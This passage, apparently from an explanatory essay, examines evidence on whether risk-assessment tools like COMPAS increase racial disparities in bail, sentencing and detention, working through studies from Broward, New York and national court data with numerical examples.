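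Angwin and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) reports that the overall error rate was similar for the two groups.

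Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarizes it, Black and white defendants with a score of 8, for example, reoffended at roughly the same rate.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The journalists applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so the data included too many people with new arrests. This doesn't affect the comparison of false positives, which involves only people without a new arrest, but it does make a high score look more predictive than it was.

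### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides could be right because police rearrested Black defendants more often than white defendants. When two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across them.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and police rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. The first score in the table has equal predictive value, meaning that the same share of people labeled high-risk are rearrested in each group. The second has equal error rates.

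| | First score, A | First score, B | Second score, A | Second score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, rearrested | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk label, not rearrested | 200 | 120 | 100 | 140 |
| Share of high-risk labels that prove right | 60% | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| False negatives, as a share of those rearrested | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positives, as a share of those not rearrested | 40% | 17% | 20% | 20% |

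Both scores label 60% of the people who will be rearrested as high-risk, which is 300 people in A and 180 in B. With the first score, 60% of high-risk labels are correct in each group, so it also mislabels 200 people in A and 120 in B. These are 40% of the 500 people in A without a new arrest and 17% of the 700 in B. The second score mislabels the same share of people without a new arrest in both groups, so its high-risk labels are correct less often in B than in A.

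In general, if *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right and *m* the false negative rate, the false positive rate is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are scores whose high-risk labels are always right or always wrong. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this soon after ProPublica's article appeared.

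The base rates in this proof are arrest rates, which depend on policing. If 40% of each group commits another crime, and police catch three quarters of the offenders in A but only half in B, the base rates are 30% and 20%, although the groups behave alike. If police rearrest 45% of the people with a certain score in each group, the score passes Northpointe's test. But at those catch rates, 60% of those people in A have committed a new crime, compared with 90% in B, so the score would overstate A's risk relative to B's.

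Some of the racial gap in scores may be avoidable even when base rates are unequal. Jabri added Broward defendants' neighbourhoods to models of their COMPAS scores and of their rearrests. Neighbourhood accounted for 19 to 24% of the gap between Black and white defendants' scores, but adding it changed the share of rearrest predictions that were correct by at most 0.04 percentage points. A score that didn't use neighbourhood could therefore have a smaller racial gap and be about as accurate.

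### Did the scores change who went to jail?

Neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's reply uses any data on bail, detention or sentences, so both would have been much the same if every judge in Broward had ignored the scores. ProPublica did describe individual Black defendants with high scores who faced high bail or long sentences, but such cases can't show what the same judges would have done without the scores.

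The cut-offs between labels offer a better test. Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, used them in a 2018 regression discontinuity study of bail in Broward. According to Barenstein, he concluded that judges sometimes used the scores to guide bail decisions, and that more time in jail before release affected defendants' later behavior, including whether they reoffended. The study seems to have remained a working paper, since Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list it under selected publications, papers under review or work in progress.

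If Cowgill is right, COMPAS was a cause of detention in Broward. How much it added to the racial gap also depends on the share of each race scored above the cut-off. Suppose a medium or high label raises the chance of detention by 5 percentage points, and 60% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants have one. Compared with a court where everyone has the same label, the scores add 5 × (0.60 − 0.35), or 1.25 points, to the gap. Cowgill's method can estimate the label's effect near the cut-off, though the effect may differ by race.

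Cowgill's second finding complicates the 2016 dispute. If a high score leads to a longer jail stay, and a longer stay makes rearrest more likely, the score helps make its own prediction come true. If everyone had a 50% chance of rearrest after a short stay and a 55% chance after a long one, even randomly assigned scores would appear to have some predictive power, because people with high scores would be held longer.

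In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied sentencing by comparing more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been earlier, and people rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement became less common for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants had higher scores.

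This is evidence against the deflationary claim from the county at the centre of the dispute. A general move towards leniency would not explain why confinement rose for high-risk people. But, as with Kentucky's reform, other changes in the courts may have contributed, such as new policies that favoured people with short records and penalised those with long ones. People sentenced before COMPAS had no scores, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers identified similar defendants from court records.

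### Training a copy of COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make the most forceful recent claim that models worsen racial bias. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they conclude that models like COMPAS exacerbate the bias in their data, and that correcting it need not leave society worse off.

They first estimated the effect of race on COMPAS scores by comparing Black people with similar people of other races. One method gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of people until the two groups looked alike, another matched individuals, and a third used a causal forest, which uses many decision trees to sort people into small, similar groups. By these estimates, Black people's scores were 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

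The appendix lists age, sex, marital status, legal status and a recommended level of supervision as the characteristics used to compare people. The recommended level of supervision may itself depend on the score. The appendix lists no measure of criminal history, although the text says that the analysis controls for it. Criminal history is a main input to COMPAS, so part of the estimate may reflect longer records. Using the same methods, the researchers estimated that married people's scores were 31 to 33% lower than unmarried people's, which could also reflect differences in their records.

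Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a logistic regression on the data and compared the racial gap in its predictions with the gap in the data. They used the disparate impact ratio, which here is the share of other people labelled high risk divided by the share of Black people labelled high risk. A ratio of 1 means equal shares. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in the model's predictions, so Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions.

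The model was trained to predict COMPAS's own score, not rearrest, so the experiment compares COMPAS with a statistical copy of itself. The model's label is "high risk", defined as a score of 6 or more in the main text and 5 or more in the appendix. The 60,789 records don't show who was arrested again, as the article acknowledges when it turns to a second dataset.

A model that copies COMPAS can show a larger racial gap than COMPAS does, even if the police and courts play no part in the increase. Suppose COMPAS labels 70% of people with one profile high risk and 20% of people with another. A copy that knows only the profiles will make the fewest mistakes if it labels everyone with the first profile high risk and nobody with the second. If half of Black people and a quarter of white people have the first profile, COMPAS labels 45% of Black people and 32.5% of white people high risk, a white-to-Black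 ratio of 0.72. The copy labels 50% and 25% high risk, a ratio of 0.5. The gap widens because the copy turns each profile's probability of a high-risk label into a yes or no.

The fall from 0.48 to 0.37 is therefore not evidence that COMPAS amplified bias in arrests or in judges' decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that minorities would be less disadvantaged without such a system, but they have no data from a court without one. They also attribute 20.58% of the final bias to the model, but that figure is the increase relative to the original bias, measured as the ratio's distance from 1. As a share of the final bias, the increase is (0.625 − 0.518)/0.625, or 17%. Even the corrected figure measures only the bias that a copy of COMPAS adds to COMPAS's scores, not the effect of COMPAS on detention.

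The same test is more informative when the labels are human decisions. The article describes an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who trained a model on lenders' decisions to approve or refuse mortgages. The model increased the racial bias in those decisions by more than 13%. A comparable study of bail would train a model on decisions judges made before their court had risk scores.

### Equal labels for almost everyone

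Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next imposed demographic parity, a fairness constraint that requires the same share of each group to get a low-risk label. They checked the predictions against new arrests in the second dataset.

The main text says that "positive" means high risk in their error tables, but the conclusion uses it to mean low risk. The table below uses it to mean low risk, because only that meaning fits the higher rearrest rate for Black defendants in Broward. It implies that police rearrested 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others, whereas the other meaning would imply 58% and 71%.

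| | Black people, ordinary model | Black people, parity model | Others, ordinary model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |
| Rearrested but labelled low risk | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |

The parity model narrowed the gap between the groups by labelling about 98% of people low risk. Out of 1,244 predictions, it made only 17 more correct ones than a rule that labelled everyone low risk. A court that followed the model would release nearly everyone, which might be a good policy but could be done without a risk score.

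Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the lost accuracy is not a real drawback, because arrest is a biased measure of crime. The premise is well supported for some offences. They cite figures showing that Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. But racial bias in arrests can't justify this model, which also gave low-risk labels to 171 of the 179 people of other races whom police rearrested. Their argument would justify it only if nearly all arrests, whatever the person's race, were poor evidence of crime.

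Equalised odds, a milder constraint that aims for equal error rates instead of equal labels, supports their case better. It reduced the racial gap in false positive rates from 17 percentage points to 5, while the number of correct predictions fell only from 952 to 944. The model made far fewer false positives, but it missed 261 of the people whom police rearrested, up from 151. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against new arrests.

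The opposing view, that fairness reduces public safety, also rests partly on Broward's data. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) retrained a model to predict violent rearrest and simulated a court that detained people according to its scores. They fixed the share of people detained at the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. With that share fixed, meeting common fairness rules meant detaining some low-risk people and releasing some higher-risk people, which led to more violent crime in the simulation. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's parity model could equalise the labels by giving hardly anyone a high-risk label, so the two studies disagree partly because only one fixed the number of people to detain. Neither study shows how Broward's judges would have responded to a different score.

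### A racial difference that appears after nine months

Northpointe argued in its defence that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tested a version of this claim that takes time into account, using ProPublica's data on about 10,000 Broward defendants.

Han and colleagues compared rearrests between two racial groups using the log-rank test, a standard method from medical trials, instead of a two-year rearrest rate. For each rearrest, the test uses the people still free and under observation to calculate the chance that the rearrested person would come from each group if both had the same risk. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. People who return to jail for another reason, such as breaking a condition of probation, are counted until that day. A two-year rate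 mishandles these people, since nobody knows whether police would otherwise have arrested them for a new crime. It also treats an arrest in the first week the same as one in the twentieth month.

To see how large a difference chance could produce, Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the race labels among people in the same risk group and recalculated the difference. They compared the largest difference on any date in the real data with the largest differences in the shuffled data, so checking many dates did not increase the risk of a false positive.

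The researchers found no racial difference within any risk group at first, but one became detectable in the low-risk group after about nine months. This difference remained when they compared only people with identical scores from 1 to 10, when they altered the scores in a direction that worked against the finding, and when they treated returns to jail differently. This could explain why studies that follow people for different lengths of time disagree about whether a COMPAS score means the same thing for both races.

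The difference may have existed from the beginning. Suppose two racial groups each had 2,000 low-risk people, with constant monthly rearrest rates of 1.3% and 1%. After one month, 26 people in one group and 20 in the other would have been rearrested, a gap that could easily be chance. After nine months, the totals would be about 222 and 173, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The test could therefore detect a difference at nine months because enough rearrests had accumulated, even if nothing in particular happened to defendants at that point.

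The people in each comparison had the same score, so the score cannot fully explain the difference. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, work and social support as an explanation. They cite research finding that disadvantaged neighbourhoods raise reoffending mainly among people whose individual risk is low, which would fit a difference found only in the low-risk group. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods could also explain the difference, because the outcome is a new arrest. So could differences in court supervision after release, or personal characteristics that COMPAS measures badly.

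The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses no data on any of them. Jabri's finding that neighbourhood hardly improves predictions counts slightly against the neighbourhood explanations, but it covers defendants at every level of risk and could miss a pattern among low-risk defendants.

The result supports part of the deflationary view, because it suggests that something other than the score contributes to racial differences in rearrest. But it doesn't show that COMPAS contributes little. Everyone in the data had a score, so there is no unscored group for comparison, and judges' use of the scores could also be affecting rearrests.

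### Can race be a cause?

Two of these studies treat race as something a researcher could change in principle. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call being Black the "treatment", as if it were a drug in a trial. Han and colleagues define fairness by what would happen if someone set a defendant's race to one value or another. According to Han and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that this approach overlooks the social meaning that makes race what it is.

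The difficulty is the interventionist requirement to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Here, that would mean changing a Black defendant's race to white while keeping his neighbourhood, schooling and arrest record the same. But if being Black in America partly consists of facing segregation and heavier policing, those factors can't all stay fixed while race changes. If they change too, the comparison is between two people who have led different lives.

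This choice changes the estimated effect of race. Suppose Black defendants' scores average 5 and white defendants' scores average 4, and half of the gap disappears when researchers compare people with similar arrest records. The effect of race is half a point if an arrest record counts as a separate characteristic, and a full point if it counts as one of the ways race affects a person's life. Researchers can't settle this with better statistics, because the disagreement is about what race is.

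Han and colleagues respond by studying perceived race, which is easier to imagine changing. A researcher could show two judges the same file with a different race on the cover and compare their decisions. This test wouldn't work for a COMPAS score. The questionnaire topics that Jabri lists do not include race, and if the formula doesn't use it either, changing the race on the form would not change the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's estimate of 12 to 19% would then have to come from other differences between the groups that their comparison did not remove. Racism may well have caused those differences, but we can't tell that from the estimate.

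The objection matters much less for studies that change the tool. In Wisconsin and Kentucky, what judges saw or heard changed, so nobody had to imagine changing a defendant's race. Researchers used race only to compare the tool's effect on Black defendants with its effect on white defendants.

Researchers still had to decide how to group defendants. The Wisconsin analysis combined Black defendants with all other nonwhite defendants. A study can also compare all defendants or only those with similar records. These choices determine which disparity a study measures, but they don't make the tool's effect on that disparity any less well defined.

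## New York bail decisions and national court data: how large are the other causes?

Part of the deflationary claim is that other causes produce the racial disparity, and a study that finds a tool has a small effect does not identify those causes. Research on New York City's bail courts measures one of them, judges' decisions. National research on courts covers several more, including sentencing laws and parole rules.

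### What New York's judges added to the gap

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) covers 595,186 cases that came before 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. In these cases, 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants were released before trial, either without conditions or by paying bail. Among cases heard in the same courtroom at about the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

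Such a gap can arise even if judges treat defendants who would behave the same way after release alike, as in the Wisconsin example of principal fairness. This is because one group may be more likely to miss court or be arrested again, which the study counts as misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants who would not commit misconduct and 60% of those who would, regardless of race. If 30% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, the judge releases 74% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants.

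Someone who knew each group's average risk could work this out from the court's records. Of every 100 Black defendants in the example, the judge releases 70, and 30 of those 70 get into trouble. If the group's average risk is 50%, meaning that 50 of the 100 would get into trouble if released, then the judge released 30 of those 50 (60%) and 40 of the other 50 (80%). The same calculation gives the same two rates for white defendants.

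Average risk is hard to measure because nobody sees how people held in jail would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues estimated it by comparing judges. New York assigns bail judges to shifts by rota, so lenient and strict judges in the same courtroom see similar defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among those defendants would show the average risk for the whole group. No judge did, but several came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimated the average risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

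On those figures, differences in risk explain 2.6 points of the 6.8-point gap. The other 4.2 points, or 62%, are a gap between Black and white defendants who would have behaved alike. Arnold and colleagues call this part disparate impact, a legal term for a practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Two other ways of extending the curve raise the share from 62% to 79%. The disparate impact would disappear only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6%, well above any of the estimates.

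If police rearrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the study would overstate their risk and understate the disparate impact. But the result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, the one risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

New York's judges usually received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the checklist may have contributed to the 4.2 points. The study cannot measure that contribution because it compares judges with one another, not decisions made with and without the checklist.

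### A colour-blind court that would fail the test

Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes* that this is the wrong test for racial bias. Groups with different levels of risk will get unequal results even from a court that ignores race and predicts as accurately as possible, as with COMPAS's error rates.

Suppose a court knows that each defendant has either a 20% or a 60% chance of misconduct. It releases everyone with a 20% chance and nobody with a 60% chance. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have a 20% chance.

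| Out of 1,000 defendants in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 250 |
| Would stay out of trouble | 600 | 500 |
| Released among those who would stay out of trouble | 400 (67%) | 200 (40%) |
| Would get into trouble | 400 | 500 |
| Released among those who would get into trouble | 100 (25%) | 50 (10%) |

Arnold and colleagues average the gaps for the two kinds of defendant, weighting each gap by how common that kind is. Here their method would classify about 21 points of the 25-point gap as disparate impact. The court treated equal risks equally, but it also jailed many people who would have behaved well, and more of them were in group B.

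The definition of discrimination in the New York study is deliberately broad, covering prejudice, false stereotypes and statistical discrimination, in which judges act on accurate predictions that differ by race. Results from a further model in the study provide evidence of both statistical discrimination and bias. The 62% is therefore the part of the gap that arises from release decisions, and prejudice accounts for an unknown fraction of it.

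Bushway and colleagues would compare defendants who look equally risky in advance, since that is all a judge can know. This is a fairer way to evaluate judges. The New York measure better shows how the decisions affect defendants, including how innocent people are harmed by belonging to a group that a court considers risky.

### Replacing New York's judges with an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), the same researchers, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, trained a machine-learning model on New York's released defendants. The model predicted misconduct from criminal history and current charges, without using race, ethnicity or gender. They set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the share actually released. They also tested a simpler model inspired by the PSA.

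| Decision-maker | Gap in release rates | Gap between defendants who would behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Simpler model | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |

If the machine-learning model had decided every case, the gap would have risen from 7.2 points to 10.4. Compared with the judges' decisions, the model would have accounted for 3.2 of those 10.4 points, or 31%. For the simpler model, the share would have been 21%. These shares are large, but they assume that an algorithm makes the final decision, and New York's judges never gave one that power.

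Most of the model's racial gap came from its mistaken recommendations to release defendants. Among people who would get into trouble if released, the published estimates imply that it recommended release for 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. The gap was only about 2 points among people who would stay out of trouble.

An earlier simulation, in Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), had more promising results. It found that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42% without more crime. Either change could also lower the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. These gains were possible because judges misjudged some extreme cases. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports that judges released about half of the riskiest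 1% of defendants, who missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants overall.

Both results can be right, because a court can use the same ranking of defendants to set different release policies. It can keep the jail population the same and detain the people with the highest scores, a policy that widened the racial gap in the later study. It can release many more people, and in the same study the gap shrank as the model's release rate rose. Or it can limit how many people from each group it detains. Better prediction reduces the harm from these policies, but someone still has to choose among them.

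Later research supports part of the 2018 result. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That is a good reason to think some judges would benefit from help, but it doesn't show that an algorithm should replace all of them.

The racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations also seems avoidable. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) measured how the model's inputs differed by race among people who would behave alike, and removed those differences. The resulting algorithms no longer had a disparate impact and predicted misconduct more accurately. Like the 2018 result, this calculation covers only recommendations, and judges elsewhere have often ignored the recommendations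 they were given.

### From arrest to parole

Bushway and colleagues review research on American courts and conclude that the most important sources of racial disparity are laws and practices that are too punitive, meaning that their burden on society outweighs the gain in safety. Black people are arrested at higher rates, so excessive punishment harms them more even if every judge is colour-blind. The review takes arrests as given and examines what happens afterwards.

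Prosecutors first decide which arrests become court cases. In Chicago, Jordan found that police bring more weak cases against Black suspects, but that the prosecutors who screen felonies don't make this disparity worse. Rehavi and Starr, however, found that among federal defendants with similar backgrounds and arrests, the typical Black defendant could expect to serve about 9% more time in prison. Almost all of the difference came from prosecutors choosing charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences.

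Money matters more at the bail stage. Bushway and colleagues analysed about 111,000 men's cases from Chicago's main felony bond court. Judges released almost 19% of non-Black men without bail, but the rate was about 6 percentage points lower for Black men with similar charges and records. Among men given $5,000 bail, which required a $500 deposit, 72% of non-Black men left jail within ten days, compared with 54% of similar Black men. The review attributes this gap to differences in wealth, and calls cash bail a form of structural racism.

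Ending cash bail may achieve less than those figures suggest. In 2018 Philadelphia's district attorney stopped requesting cash bail for many offences. Ouss and Stevenson found that judges then set it less often, but that just as many people stayed in jail. Most of the people who no longer had to pay bail could have paid it and been released anyway.

Most of the raw racial gap in sentencing disappears when researchers compare similar cases. Black people convicted in New York State were about 70% more likely than white people to go to prison. Ridgeway and colleagues compared people with similar crimes and criminal histories and found a difference of about 7.5%, although it was still 36% in one county. Such comparisons can hide bias from earlier stages. If Rehavi and Starr had compared only defendants with the same final charges, they would have missed the bias in how prosecutors chose those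 charges.

The best evidence that laws matter comes from reforms to parole and probation. People under supervision can go to prison for breaking a rule, for example by moving house without permission, even if they commit no new crime. Several states have restricted the use of prison for these technical violations.

| Reform | What changed | Effect on racial disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 2000 | Some people who had gone to prison for technical violations no longer faced supervision afterwards | A 17-point gap in returns to custody disappeared |
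| North Carolina, 2011 | Milder penalties replaced prison for some probation violations | The gap in revocations, which send people to prison, disappeared |
| California, 2011 | Most people on parole no longer returned to prison for technical violations | The gap between Black and white men in institutions fell from 7.8 to 6.5 points by 2014 |
| Illinois, 2022 | Supervision after lower-level felonies fell from 12 months to 6 | Returns to prison fell by similar amounts for Black and other people |

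The formula for the tool's share also works for laws. In Kansas, the old rule accounted for all 17 points of the gap in returns to custody. This is strong evidence because Sakoda's study of the reform had a comparison group of people with similar convictions whom the law did not cover. New convictions that led to prison did not measurably increase. In California, the share is 1.3/7.8, or 17%, but that figure compares the state before and after a period with several reforms, so other changes may have contributed.

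The old rules could produce these gaps even if officers were not prejudiced. In North Carolina, officers often began proceedings because someone had failed to pay fees. An officer who applied that rule to everyone would have sent more poor people to prison, and therefore more Black people. Rose, who studied the reform, also found that officers' revocations predicted reoffending less accurately for Black people. Among people whom officers would have sent to prison under the old rules, about a third of Black people reoffended under the new rules, compared with 55% of non-Black people.

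Bushway and colleagues also simulated three national reforms: releasing most people charged with nonviolent offences before trial, ending prison for technical parole violations, and halving prison admissions for nonviolent convictions. Together these would reduce the number of people in jails and state prisons by more than 40%, and the number of Black people held there by well over 300,000. Removing the bias that Rehavi and Starr found would reduce the number of Black federal prisoners by fewer than 10,000.

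That comparison exaggerates the difference between changing laws and changing officials. The three reforms are sweeping and apply to every state, while the alternative corrects one decision in the much smaller federal system. The simulation shows how far large changes in the law could reduce imprisonment, but it assumes that states would adopt them and that crime would not rise enough to reverse the reduction.

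### Why New York's result is different

Bushway and colleagues find mostly small differences in how courts treat comparable defendants, whereas the New York study attributes most of the racial gap in release to judges' decisions. These findings can both be correct because they explain different disparities. Judges could cause most of the gap in release in New York but little of the much larger national gap in imprisonment. New York's judges could affect only people whom police had already brought to court. About 30% of Black defendants stayed in jail, compared with 23% of white defendants, a gap of 7 percentage points. Nationally, there were 1,446 Black prisoners for every 100,000 Black adults in 2019, more than five times the rate of 263 for every 100,000 white adults.

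The studies also differ on what causes detention when a judge sets bail and a poor defendant can't pay. The New York study, by Arnold and colleagues, treats the detention as part of the judge's decision, while Bushway and colleagues treat it as an effect of cash bail. Arnold and colleagues partly separated the two by looking only at release without bail, where ability to pay isn't a factor. Judges' decisions still accounted for 3.2 points of a 5.8-point gap, or 55%.

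Bushway and colleagues also measure disparity as an absolute gap instead of a ratio, because the gap reflects how many people the system harms. By that measure, a law that halved both imprisonment rates would halve the disparity, although Black adults would still be 5.5 times as likely to be in prison.

### Prison growth came before the software

National imprisonment figures are a rough check on timing. The American incarceration rate rose more than fivefold between 1975 and 2007, mostly because of harsher treatment after arrest. According to Neal and Rick, cited in the review, the rate would have risen by 25 to 40% between 1985 and 2005, instead of almost 145%, if courts had kept treating each type of arrest as they did in 1985.

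Predictive policing began to spread only at the end of that period, and incarceration then fell through the 2010s. The software therefore can't have started mass imprisonment or the large racial gap that came with it. Changes in the law fit the timing better. The gap between federal sentences for Black and white defendants narrowed sharply between 2009 and 2018, after Congress made mandatory minimum sentences harder to apply in crack cocaine cases and prosecutors brought fewer such cases. Light found that judges hardly changed how they treated comparable defendants.

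This check cannot rule out a smaller effect. National figures combine places that used the tools with places that did not, and the prison population includes people sentenced many years earlier. Imprisonment might have fallen faster or more slowly without the software. Most of the tools also affect patrols or bail, so much of their effect would appear in arrests and local jails instead of prisons.

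### Hiding race from prosecutors

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports that omit race, names and skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested software they had built to redact these reports. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The software uses a language model to remove the relevant words, which requires distinguishing, for example, a Black suspect from a black car.

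Hiding a defendant's race from the prosecutor comes closer to isolating the effect of race on a decision than comparing Black and white defendants does, because the evidence and the charges that police propose stay the same and only the prosecutor's information changes. But the test works only if the prosecutor can't guess the defendant's race.

Walia and colleagues tested whether redacted police reports still reveal race by training models on 1,445 reports from 36 states to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. With the full report, the area under the curve within each county was 0.82. The redactions California law requires reduced it to 0.70. The researchers' software also removes locations and more physical details, which reduced it to 0.63, compared with 0.53 for a model given little more than the county's population and the alleged offence. Prosecutors may be better or worse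 than a model at guessing race, but the redactions required by law clearly leave some clues to it.

The study tests the software and does not measure whether charging decisions changed. The researchers have completed a randomised trial to measure that. An earlier study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, which Bushway and colleagues discuss, found that hiding race had little effect on charging, apparently because the prosecutors had shown little racial bias beforehand. If so, a null result would suggest that the disparity entered elsewhere, such as in the arrests, and not that the redaction had failed.

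Even with perfect redaction, a case file reflects the police's choices. A race-blind prosecutor can drop weak cases for lack of evidence, which matters if officers bring weaker cases against Black suspects, as in Chicago. But if officers find drugs on Black drivers more often because they search them more often, the evidence may be sound, leaving the prosecutor no reason to drop the case.

### Does one cause dominate?

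When causes multiply each other's effects, a disparity can't be divided into a small share for the tool and a large share for everything else. Such a division is easy to infer when deflationists say, as they often do, that structural causes dominate, or that one of them, such as policing, is the main cause, as Hung and Yen say of Chicago.

Suppose police arrest 60 of every 1,000 Black residents and 20 of every 1,000 white residents each year, and judges detain 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. The table shows the effect of lowering the Black rate to the white rate for arrests, detention, or both.

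| Change | Detained per 1,000 Black residents | Detained per 1,000 white residents | Gap | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4 | 14 | – |
| Equal arrest rates | 6 | 4 | 2 | 86% |
| Equal detention rates | 12 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Unequal arrests account for 86% of the gap and unequal detention for 43%. These add up to 129% because 4 of the 14 extra detentions require both causes. Equalizing either arrests or detention would prevent those 4, so both percentages include them.

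Averaging each reform's effect over the two possible orders makes the shares add up to 100%. Equalising arrests reduces the gap by 12 if it comes first and by 8 if it comes second, an average of 10. Equalising detention reduces it by 6 or 2, an average of 4. The shares are then 71% and 29%. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't measure what a city would gain from either reform alone.

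Arrests matter more in this example by any of these methods, so it is fair to call them the dominant cause. But in other cases two causes can each account for most of a gap. Suppose police arrested 40 Black and 20 white residents per 1,000, and judges detained 40% of the Black arrestees and 20% of the white ones. The gap in detention would be 12 per 1,000. Lowering the Black rate to the white rate at either stage would reduce the gap to 4, a fall of two thirds, so either policing or the courts could truthfully be called the main cause.

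A tool's share of a disparity also depends on where the disparity is measured. If a risk score in the first example had raised the detention rate for Black defendants from 29% to 30%, it would account for 1 of the 10 percentage points between Black and white defendants in court, or 10% of the gap. Among residents, the same detentions would account for 0.6 of the 14 extra detentions per 1,000, or about 4%, because unequal arrests make the total gap much larger. The deflationary claim can therefore be true of a city's population but more doubtful for the defendants in its courts.

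### Laws that researchers can test, and what is left over

Some structural causes, such as Kansas's supervision rule, pass the same causal test as a risk score. Researchers can study a bail rule, a mandatory minimum or a limit on parole revocations in the same way if a legislature changes it for some people but not others.

Segregation and poverty are harder to test because no single change would remove them. Ending segregation could mean new housing laws, subsidies for families who move, or a different history since 1945, and each would affect crime, policing and wealth differently. Researchers can test individual pieces, for example by comparing later arrests among winners and losers if a city gave out housing subsidies by lottery. This would measure the effect of the subsidy, which might be much smaller than the effect of segregation over several generations.

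Without such a test, people often attribute whatever the tool doesn't explain to structural causes. If a trial finds that a score adds 1 point to a 15-point gap, the other 14 could come from the police, the judges, cash bail, the quality of defence lawyers or real differences in behaviour, none of which the trial measures. The score's small effect supports the first half of the deflationary claim, but attributing the remaining 14 points to poverty or segregation requires separate evidence.

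The 7.5% difference that remained unexplained in New York State's sentencing data might reflect biased judges, or facts about the cases that the records left out. Critics of the courts can therefore be wrong to treat an unexplained gap as prejudice.

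## When reweighting, fairness constraints or threshold changes fail

A fix to a tool can fail for several reasons, and only some of them support the claim that the tool adds little to a disparity. If engineers make a score fairer and the racial gap in detention stays the same, the score may still have been causing much of the gap. If it wasn't, that would fit Hung and Yen's view that revising an algorithm plays only a limited part in reducing discrimination.

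### Where each fix acts

Developers train a risk tool's model on past records. The model gives each person a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label or recommendation. An official then makes a decision, which affects what happens to the person.

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. Suppose the records cover 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and police rearrested 60 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white ones. If race and rearrest were unrelated, we would expect 50 in each group. Reweighting therefore counts each rearrested Black defendant as 50/60 of a record and each Black defendant without a new arrest as 50/40, and does the reverse for white defendants. Both groups then have a weighted rearrest rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to treat inputs linked to race as signs of risk. A gap in scores usually remains, because earlier arrests still predict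 new ones and Black defendants have more earlier arrests.

A fairness constraint changes how the model learns, or adjusts its output afterwards. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A common way to add a constraint is to minimise

error + λ × racial gap,

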